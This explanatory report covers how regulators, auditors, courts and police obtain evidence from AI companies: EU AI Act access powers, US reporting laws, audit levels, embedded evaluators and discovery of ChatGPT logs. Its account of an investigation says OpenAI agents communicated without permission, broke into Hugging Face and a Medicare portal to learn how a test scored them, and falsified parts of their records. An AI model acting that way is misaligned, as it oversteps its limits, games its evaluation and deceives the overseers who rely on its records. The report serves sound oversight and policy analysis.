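AI developers mostly choose what evidence to give outsiders. But the European Commission can order a company to open a model for testing and fine the company if it refuses. American states mainly require developers to report on themselves, and independent evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them.

### The European Commission

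The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two main powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. One, set out in Article 91 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024), lets it request the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to draw up, plus any additional information needed to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission made its first binding requests in August 2026.

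The other power is to test the model itself. *Article 92* allows the European Commission's AI Office to do this for two reasons. The first is to check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The second is to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and in this case the Office doesn't have to ask for documents first. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

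The power to investigate serious risks covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari notes that this threshold ignores the computation a model uses after training. A model can sometimes make up for less training by reasoning for longer or choosing among many generated answers. In his illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ calculations in training might need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold. The Commission could still test such a model for compliance, but only after documents had proved insufficient.

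#### What access can include

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access the Commission can ask for. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation. Within that limit, the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and access to everything the provider's own employees can reach.

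It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This helps keep test questions secret, as the enclave did in Google's double-blind audit. But the provider loses a record of how the evaluators used its model, so if the weights later leaked, it would be harder to establish whether the evaluators were responsible.

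The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. To judge their independence, it considers any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably necessary, because many people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

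#### The provider's rights, and the public's

Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider also gets the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A few of the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not pass on what they read. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market.

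The public has no comparable rights. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, so someone who uses a chatbot might never learn that the Commission had tested it.

### National authorities in Europe

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but their access to source code is limited. Under Article 74 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, an authority must make a reasoned request for the code. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must have exhausted checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient.

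An authority has to try other methods before it can read a hiring tool's code, while the Commission can go straight to a frontier model's weights if it is investigating a systemic risk. This difference seems sensible, because a hiring tool's decisions usually show whether it treats groups of applicants differently, but a dangerous ability in a frontier model may not show up in ordinary use.

Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it once it has served its purpose. The implementing regulation extends these duties to the Commission's outside experts.

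The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But amendments made in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, the provider of a hiring tool may not have kept any logs to give an authority that asks for them.

### The United States

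No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article. They report that two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five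 years. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public instead gets an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A reporting duty is a small burden on a developer and exposes few of its secrets, but it works only if the developer notices an incident and decides that it meets the legal definition. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's power to demand access to a model.

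A state can get more through the courts. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, but if the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also begun investigating the industry. Lawsuits and investigations can produce a lot of evidence, but usually long after the event, and companies often persuade courts to seal the most sensitive material.

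#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of several major AI companies voluntarily signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to bring in independent outside auditors. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. The administration has set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is working on ways for companies to report incidents to the government. The force isn't a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

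The government would also struggle to check the auditors' work. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay the auditors, so that auditors don't depend on the companies they examine.

### Four levels of audit

An auditor's access limits how strong its findings can be. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

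| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; systems the company doesn't mention |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the system's internal workings; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
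| 3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; all weights and training data; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware for tampering | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

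A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but the auditor largely takes the company's word for which system is being tested. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one in service. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

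At level 4, auditors would use hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced visits, several teams that share no suppliers, and rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing power. Even with these tools, Brundage and colleagues expect that ruling out deliberate deception will require people on site. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

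The proposal's lead author works for AVERI, the non-profit that audited Google's model, and several co-authors work for other evaluators, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But they also recommend an independent body that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Auditors also need to be free to disagree with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research and development. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. These weaknesses would have been harder to spot from Anthropic's report alone.

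### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an example of voluntary access after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

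#### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Within it, the investigators could address seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

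The last question was OpenAI's request. The others resembled questions that METR had recommended for investigations of this kind.

The investigators were originally scheduled to spend two days on site but spent six. During their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

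They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. Comparing separate records in this way can reveal omissions, although OpenAI supplied both sets.

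The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test scored them. Some had also falsified small parts of their records.

#### What they could not examine

The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. Several subjects were outside the agreed scope:

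- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended, including events after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

These questions matter most for judging whether something similar could happen again. METR was also not asked to confirm anything in OpenAI's separate report, which it hadn't seen before publication, so it did not check OpenAI's claim that its expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

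According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would require letting investigators run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model or examine its training.

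The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did much of the reading, and METR warns that the agents were often unreliable. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered some of the agents in the incident. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to the model, and METR took no other payment.

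#### What they could publish

The investigators could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and they paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

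That statement helps because readers learn whether the redactions affected the argument, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR also admits that it considered its relationship with OpenAI, and the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, when deciding on wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

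### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The two companies have since done this in different ways.

#### Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to Anthropic's internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted information.

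Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic excludes the models' design because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. Within METR, even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A regulator sends those examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

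METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. If a review from this level never appears, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing interesting or found something Anthropic wanted to keep private.

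Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's first named partner for this work was Accenture, a consulting company. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind. Accenture has more to lose from a critical report than an evaluator with its own funding, though it may still do careful work.

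#### OpenAI

OpenAI had already let outside researchers examine its monitoring system more closely. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but they haven't verified the fixes.

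In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team has the most detailed published terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

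Apollo's access to OpenAI is considerably limited. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that it covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically difficult to provide, sensitive for security or commercially valuable. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, but Apollo will often have to trust OpenAI's stated reason.

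The other teams have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will help analyse models during training. According to ITPro, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings.

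In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He seems right about the gap, since an ordinary employee doesn't need the company to approve every colleague they talk to. But the pilots may lead to broader access, and OpenAI had no legal duty to start them.

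The most encouraging change since the summer is that evaluators have more freedom to say what they were not allowed to see. This helps readers tell whether an investigation found no problem or couldn't look for one, though it doesn't give evaluators any more data.

### Telling the Australian government

All these arrangements concern what evaluators learn, but organisations that agents break into also need to be told quickly. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later.

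A company may need some of that time to confirm what happened and whom it affected. But an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't change its passwords or check for missing records until somebody tells it. Hugging Face, by contrast, cut off the agents' access itself on 13 July.

The American reporting laws would have helped little. Even if an incident like this met their definitions, the developer would have to report it to officials in California or New York, who might not pass the report on to Canberra. The White House accord sets no deadline. The incident channel that the United States and China have discussed would not have covered this case either, since it would link only those two governments. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly would be more useful, and the developer would have to reveal no more about its models than the victim needs to protect itself.

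### Which limits appear in which rules

Most of these arrangements limit whoever asks for evidence in similar ways. The table compares the EU's two powers to examine AI systems with the terms companies have given embedded evaluators.

| Limit | Commission access to general-purpose models | National access to high-risk source code | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons | The authority must make a reasoned request | The company and the evaluator agree on the scope |
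| Necessity | Access must suit the aims of the evaluation | The code must be necessary to assess compliance | Varies; Apollo gets what it needs to study the agreed questions |
| Least intrusive means | Documents come first when checking compliance, but not when investigating systemic risk | Other checks must have been exhausted or proved insufficient | No general rule |
| Confidentiality | Experts must keep secrets and protect data | Authorities must protect data and delete them after use | Contracts, secure devices and redactions |
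| Right of challenge | The provider can object to experts and answer findings before a fine | The company can normally respond before the authority acts against it | The company can require redactions; METR can publicly question them at Anthropic |

SB 53, by contrast, specifies what developers must report, so nobody has to justify a request. It still protects confidentiality through redactions and the exemption from public-records requests.

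The right of challenge belongs almost entirely to the developer. Before closing a case that began with a complaint from a company that builds on a model, the Commission must ask that company for its views. The implementing regulation gives no right to be consulted to people who only use the model, or whose data its agents took.

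## When can courts and police obtain what people told an AI?

In the United States, a court can order an AI company to hand over conversations that are relevant to a lawsuit, even if the people who had them are not involved in it. Police can get a suspect's conversations with a warrant, and sometimes a company goes to the police on its own initiative. The best publicly documented court demand is from a copyright case in which a judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and later another 88 million.

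### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers later joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, and whether people used its answers instead of reading the news. The obvious place to look was OpenAI's output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

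In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting these logs. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including "temporary" chats and conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" violation of privacy and said that full compliance would require rebuilding parts of its core data infrastructure. Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider (Wang, 2025, *Order*). The duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted until late September.

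The two sides also disagreed about how many logs the publishers could examine. The publishers asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, though the law firm Anderson Kill puts their original request at 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted that as a first step. The sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' chats. In *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the lawyer Andrew Lee (2026) describes the sample as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, but he also puts the total in the tens of billions, which would make the sample about 0.1% or less.

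Samples this large make sense because the publishers were looking for something rare. OpenAI had itself relied on Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of conversations with the feature in question, e is the acceptable error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If one conversation in 10,000 repeats an article, measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 3.8 million conversations. If the rate is one in 100,000, it takes about 38 million. At that lower rate, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations, and the estimate could be off by about 14% either way.

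In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million logs for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Her *Order* states that OpenAI had failed to explain why users needed more protection than they already had from its removal of identifying details and the court's existing protective order, which restricts how the parties use the evidence. She also cited a similar case against Anthropic, in which a California judge had ordered the company to produce an entire sample of five million records.

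OpenAI objected that each log was a complete conversation with several questions and answers, as Brodkin (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order*, reports. In a letter to the judge, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the company's concern for privacy "a pretext". On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but found that three safeguards protected them adequately:

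- the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million
- the removal of identifying details
- the protective order

Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers could search the logs but could not copy or print irrelevant material.

Stein also distinguished the logs from wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That is a fair point about how OpenAI got the conversations, but we can infer little from it about whom the users expected to read them. Lee doubts that the second safeguard, removing identifying details, always protects people, since that depends on what they revealed in the chat.

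### What the publishers accuse OpenAI of

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. It had used an AI redaction tool with extra layers of its own. At a hearing a month later, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per log, which she called "mind boggling", and said the data was "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

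In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. They predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes them as "recently discovered".

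The publishers dispute that description. In a motion filed on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had already assembled 78 million conversations without identifying details by June 2023, before any of them sued. They say OpenAI collected these for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text, and had tools to search for their articles all along. Yet in May 2025, an OpenAI engineer swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. That August, he estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million logs would take three to four weeks.

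The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of logs that it should have kept, some of them after the May 2025 order. Many were conversations that users had deleted or had told ChatGPT not to save. Other deletions removed conversations from the agreed sample, and OpenAI replaced them with different ones. The publishers say OpenAI replaced over two million conversations, or a tenth of the sample, but their breakdown lists a little over a million deleted logs and 731,402 lost to a "processing error", which together are closer to 9%.

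They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that ChatGPT systematically repeated their work. They also want their legal costs.

These are allegations, and most of the testimony behind them is redacted in the public version of the motion. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on* (2026). The company has said that the 78 million conversations come from the same pool as the sample, and that the publishers had been able to inspect them since April 2025. It denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search in a filing covered by *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on the July motion when OpenAI filed that response in mid-August.

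### Would a verified search have been enough?

OpenAI's keyword offer would have kept most users' conversations from being handed over, but the publishers would have had to trust that OpenAI searched every log and reported every match. Existing methods could have removed much of the need for that trust. OpenAI could have published a cryptographic commitment to the 20 million logs on the day the parties agreed on them, then run the search in a secure enclave with software that both sides had read. The publishers would have known if a log later changed or disappeared, although a commitment can't recover deleted text.

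The answer would still have depended on the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program looks for 50 consecutive words from an article and finds 400 conversations, another looks for 15 consecutive words and finds 6,000, and a third looks for close paraphrases and finds 90,000. All three counts could come with valid proofs, and the two sides would disagree about which one mattered. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar point when they told Wang that Project Giraffe's analysis addressed "a different question" from the publishers', though a closely related one.

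A keyword search also can't show whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers. Someone who asks for the day's news and gets a summary may not visit a newspaper's website, even if the summary copies none of its sentences. This matters for OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, because courts consider the effect on the market for the original. Wang therefore found that conversations without any of the publishers' text were relevant too, and proof that OpenAI had run its keyword search honestly wouldn't have changed that.

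An AI model inside the enclave could have sorted all 20 million conversations by purpose and released only totals, much as Clio does. A neutral expert could have checked its classifications against a few thousand real conversations. That would have exposed far fewer people than giving all 20 million to the other side's lawyers.

The publishers also had evidence that didn't expose any users' chats. In *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, Arab News reports that they quoted ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, describing the company's products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. His statement is relevant, though it is an executive's opinion and not a measurement.

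#### Who would choose the search?

Neither OpenAI nor the publishers should choose the search alone, because OpenAI has an obvious interest in a narrow one and the publishers have an interest too. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after the company complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

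The court could let each side propose a fixed number of searches before anyone sees a result, and have a neutral expert run them all. The limit would stop either side from trying hundreds of searches and reporting only the most favorable one. It would also make searching for particular people harder. Users would still have nobody arguing for them unless the court appointed someone.

#### Would a proof of correct redaction have helped?

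OpenAI could in principle have proved that a particular program turned the original logs into the redacted ones. But such a proof can be valid even when the program removes so much that the data are useless, so OpenAI's extra layers of redaction would have passed.

A random check would have worked better. If OpenAI had committed to each redacted passage separately, a neutral expert could have asked it to open 300 at random. If a tenth of all the redactions covered no personal information, the expert would have found about 30 such passages. The expert could also have tested a small batch before OpenAI applied the tool to the entire sample, which might have saved the parties a month.

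Proof of this kind would not have settled whether OpenAI had a search tool, because a company can't easily prove that it doesn't have one. To find out, the publishers needed internal documents and a witness under oath, and Wang had to order the witness to testify again because he was badly prepared for his first session.

### Warrants and privilege

Criminal cases usually concern one person's conversations, so relevance is easier to establish. The defendant may argue that the conversations are privileged, meaning that the law protects them from disclosure to the other side. In American law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communication with a lawyer, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

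In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal fraud case in New York, the defendant had used Claude to prepare for conversations with his lawyer. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither rule protected those exchanges. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose conversations to the authorities. Rakoff called the issue "a question of first impression nationwide", meaning no American court had decided it before.

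Rakoff left open whether the result would be different if a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude. A lawyer's talk to the Ethereum Foundation, published by Mondaq, therefore goes too far in interpreting the decision to mean that such chats could never be privileged. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, let a woman representing herself keep her ChatGPT exchanges private as work product. People who use a chatbot to prepare for court thus can't yet be sure what the other side may see.

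The Fifth Amendment right to silence does little to protect what people told an AI. It stops the government from forcing people to testify against themselves, but it doesn't protect the contents of documents they created voluntarily. The talk argues that prompts deserve more protection than other documents because people write them with no audience in mind, which makes them close to a transcript of someone's thoughts. That describes some conversations reasonably well, such as those about an illness, but it fits less well when someone has an agent send emails or move money, because those are actions.

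#### Searching everyone to find one person

Police can also start with a prompt and ask the AI company who wrote it. The same talk describes a warrant that the US Department of Homeland Security obtained in a child abuse investigation. An unidentified man had told an undercover agent that he used an AI chatbot. The warrant ordered the AI company to find matching prompts and identify the user who wrote them.

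How intrusive the search is depends heavily on its terms. A distinctive sentence that the suspect quoted to an agent will probably match one account. A topic, such as how to leave the country or where to get an abortion, could match thousands of accounts, nearly all belonging to innocent people. A judge who approves such a warrant could fix the exact terms, set a maximum number of matches, and require the company to report the number of matches before it reveals any names. An attested search could then show the judge that the company had used only those terms.

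Published counts of government requests, such as the ones OpenAI releases twice a year, may treat a request to search every user's prompts the same as a request for one named account. Separate totals would give the public much more information without revealing anything about an investigation.

### When a company contacts the police

American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, they may disclose messages to the police but generally don't have to, so each company decides whether to report threats of violence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might contact the police if its human reviewers concluded that a user posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

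Such a policy failed in Canada. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't show credible or imminent planning. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

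OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for referrals more flexible and would set up a direct contact with the Mounted Police. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. That may be true, but the company wrote the criteria knowing what had happened, so this case can't show how well they will work.

A lower threshold will also lead to police reports about many harmless people. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations, and they will still miss some planners and report some harmless people. A referral can also endanger a person in a mental health crisis if it brings armed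 officers to the door.

After an attack, the public has to rely on the company's account of why it stayed silent. It would help if the company recorded every serious decision as it was made, with the policy version and the reason, and published a cryptographic commitment to each record. An inquiry could later open only the record it needed and check that nobody had rewritten it.

### Proposals to limit access

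Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers and doctors owe professional duties and can lose their licences for breaking them. A broad privilege could also protect OpenAI itself, which has invoked its users' privacy to resist producing evidence in a case against it. Giving the privilege to users could prevent this, because they could waive it to sue the company. The privilege would also need exceptions, like the one that applies when a client uses a lawyer to plan a crime.

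A simpler proposal is for AI companies to keep less data. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", the law lecturer Ryan Kriger told Bloomberg Government. But once an American company expects a lawsuit, it has to stop routinely deleting relevant records. A company as big as OpenAI is nearly always in court, so a promise to delete conversations after 30 days may offer little protection. Judges could reduce this problem by ordering companies to preserve a random sample of records instead of all of them.

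The talk to the Ethereum Foundation proposes a "Zero-Knowledge Firewall", under which companies would never hold a record linking a person to her conversations. A user would prove that she has paid, or is over 18, without giving her name. Crapis and Buterin's scheme for anonymous payments would provide part of this. But conversations often contain names, addresses and other clues, so a company that can read the text may still be able to work out who wrote it.

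To remove that risk, the company would have to be unable to read the conversations. It could process them in an enclave and store them only under a key the user holds. The table compares how these limits would affect three people who want evidence from the company.

| Limit | A publisher who wants a large sample | Police who want to know who wrote a prompt | A user who needs her own conversation |
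|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege that belongs to users | Needs an exception for samples without names | Need an exception, such as one for planning a crime | Can waive the privilege |
| Short retention | Gets recent logs and anything a court has ordered the company to keep | Can search only recent prompts | Must save a copy before the deadline |
| No link between conversations and names | Can still get a sample | Get the text but no name, unless the text gives it away | Must show which conversation is hers |
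| Conversations the company can't read | Gets nothing from the company | Get nothing from the company | Must rely on her own copy |

Even the last design doesn't protect someone whose devices hold the conversations. In *Heppner*, federal agents seized the defendant's devices from his home, so it would have made no difference if Anthropic had been unable to read his conversations.

The main objection to these designs is that they also destroy evidence victims and defendants need. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, after finding his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. If he had deleted them and OpenAI had kept nothing it could read, his parents might never have known what the chatbot told him. An innocent suspect might likewise need a conversation to show what he was doing at a particular time, or that a question he asked was harmless.

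Users' own copies of their conversations can meet part of this need if the company stores commitments that show the copies are genuine. Police can seize a suspect's phone without searching anyone else's conversations. But a guilty user can delete his copy, and the people he has harmed have no copy to produce. Police also need to know whose phone to seize. In the child abuse investigation they didn't, so they asked the AI company to search for the suspect.

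## Could countries check each other's AI without opening their data centres?

Countries could probably check each other's AI without opening their data centres, at least for work done in large ones, but no known system can do this yet. Two countries that agree to limit how they train or use AI would each want proof that the other is keeping the agreement. Neither would let the other examine its models, training data or military work, and no court can issue a warrant to search a rival state's computers.

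### The warhead precedent

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. When a country promises to dismantle a warhead, an inspector may want to confirm that the warhead is real. A detailed image would confirm this, but it would also reveal the design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method, meaning one that lets the inspector confirm the warhead is real without learning its design.

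The country being inspected fires neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each spot. Before the test, the country secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at one spot, the country might preload that detector with 700. For a genuine warhead, every detector then reads about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through at that spot would give a reading of 1,150.

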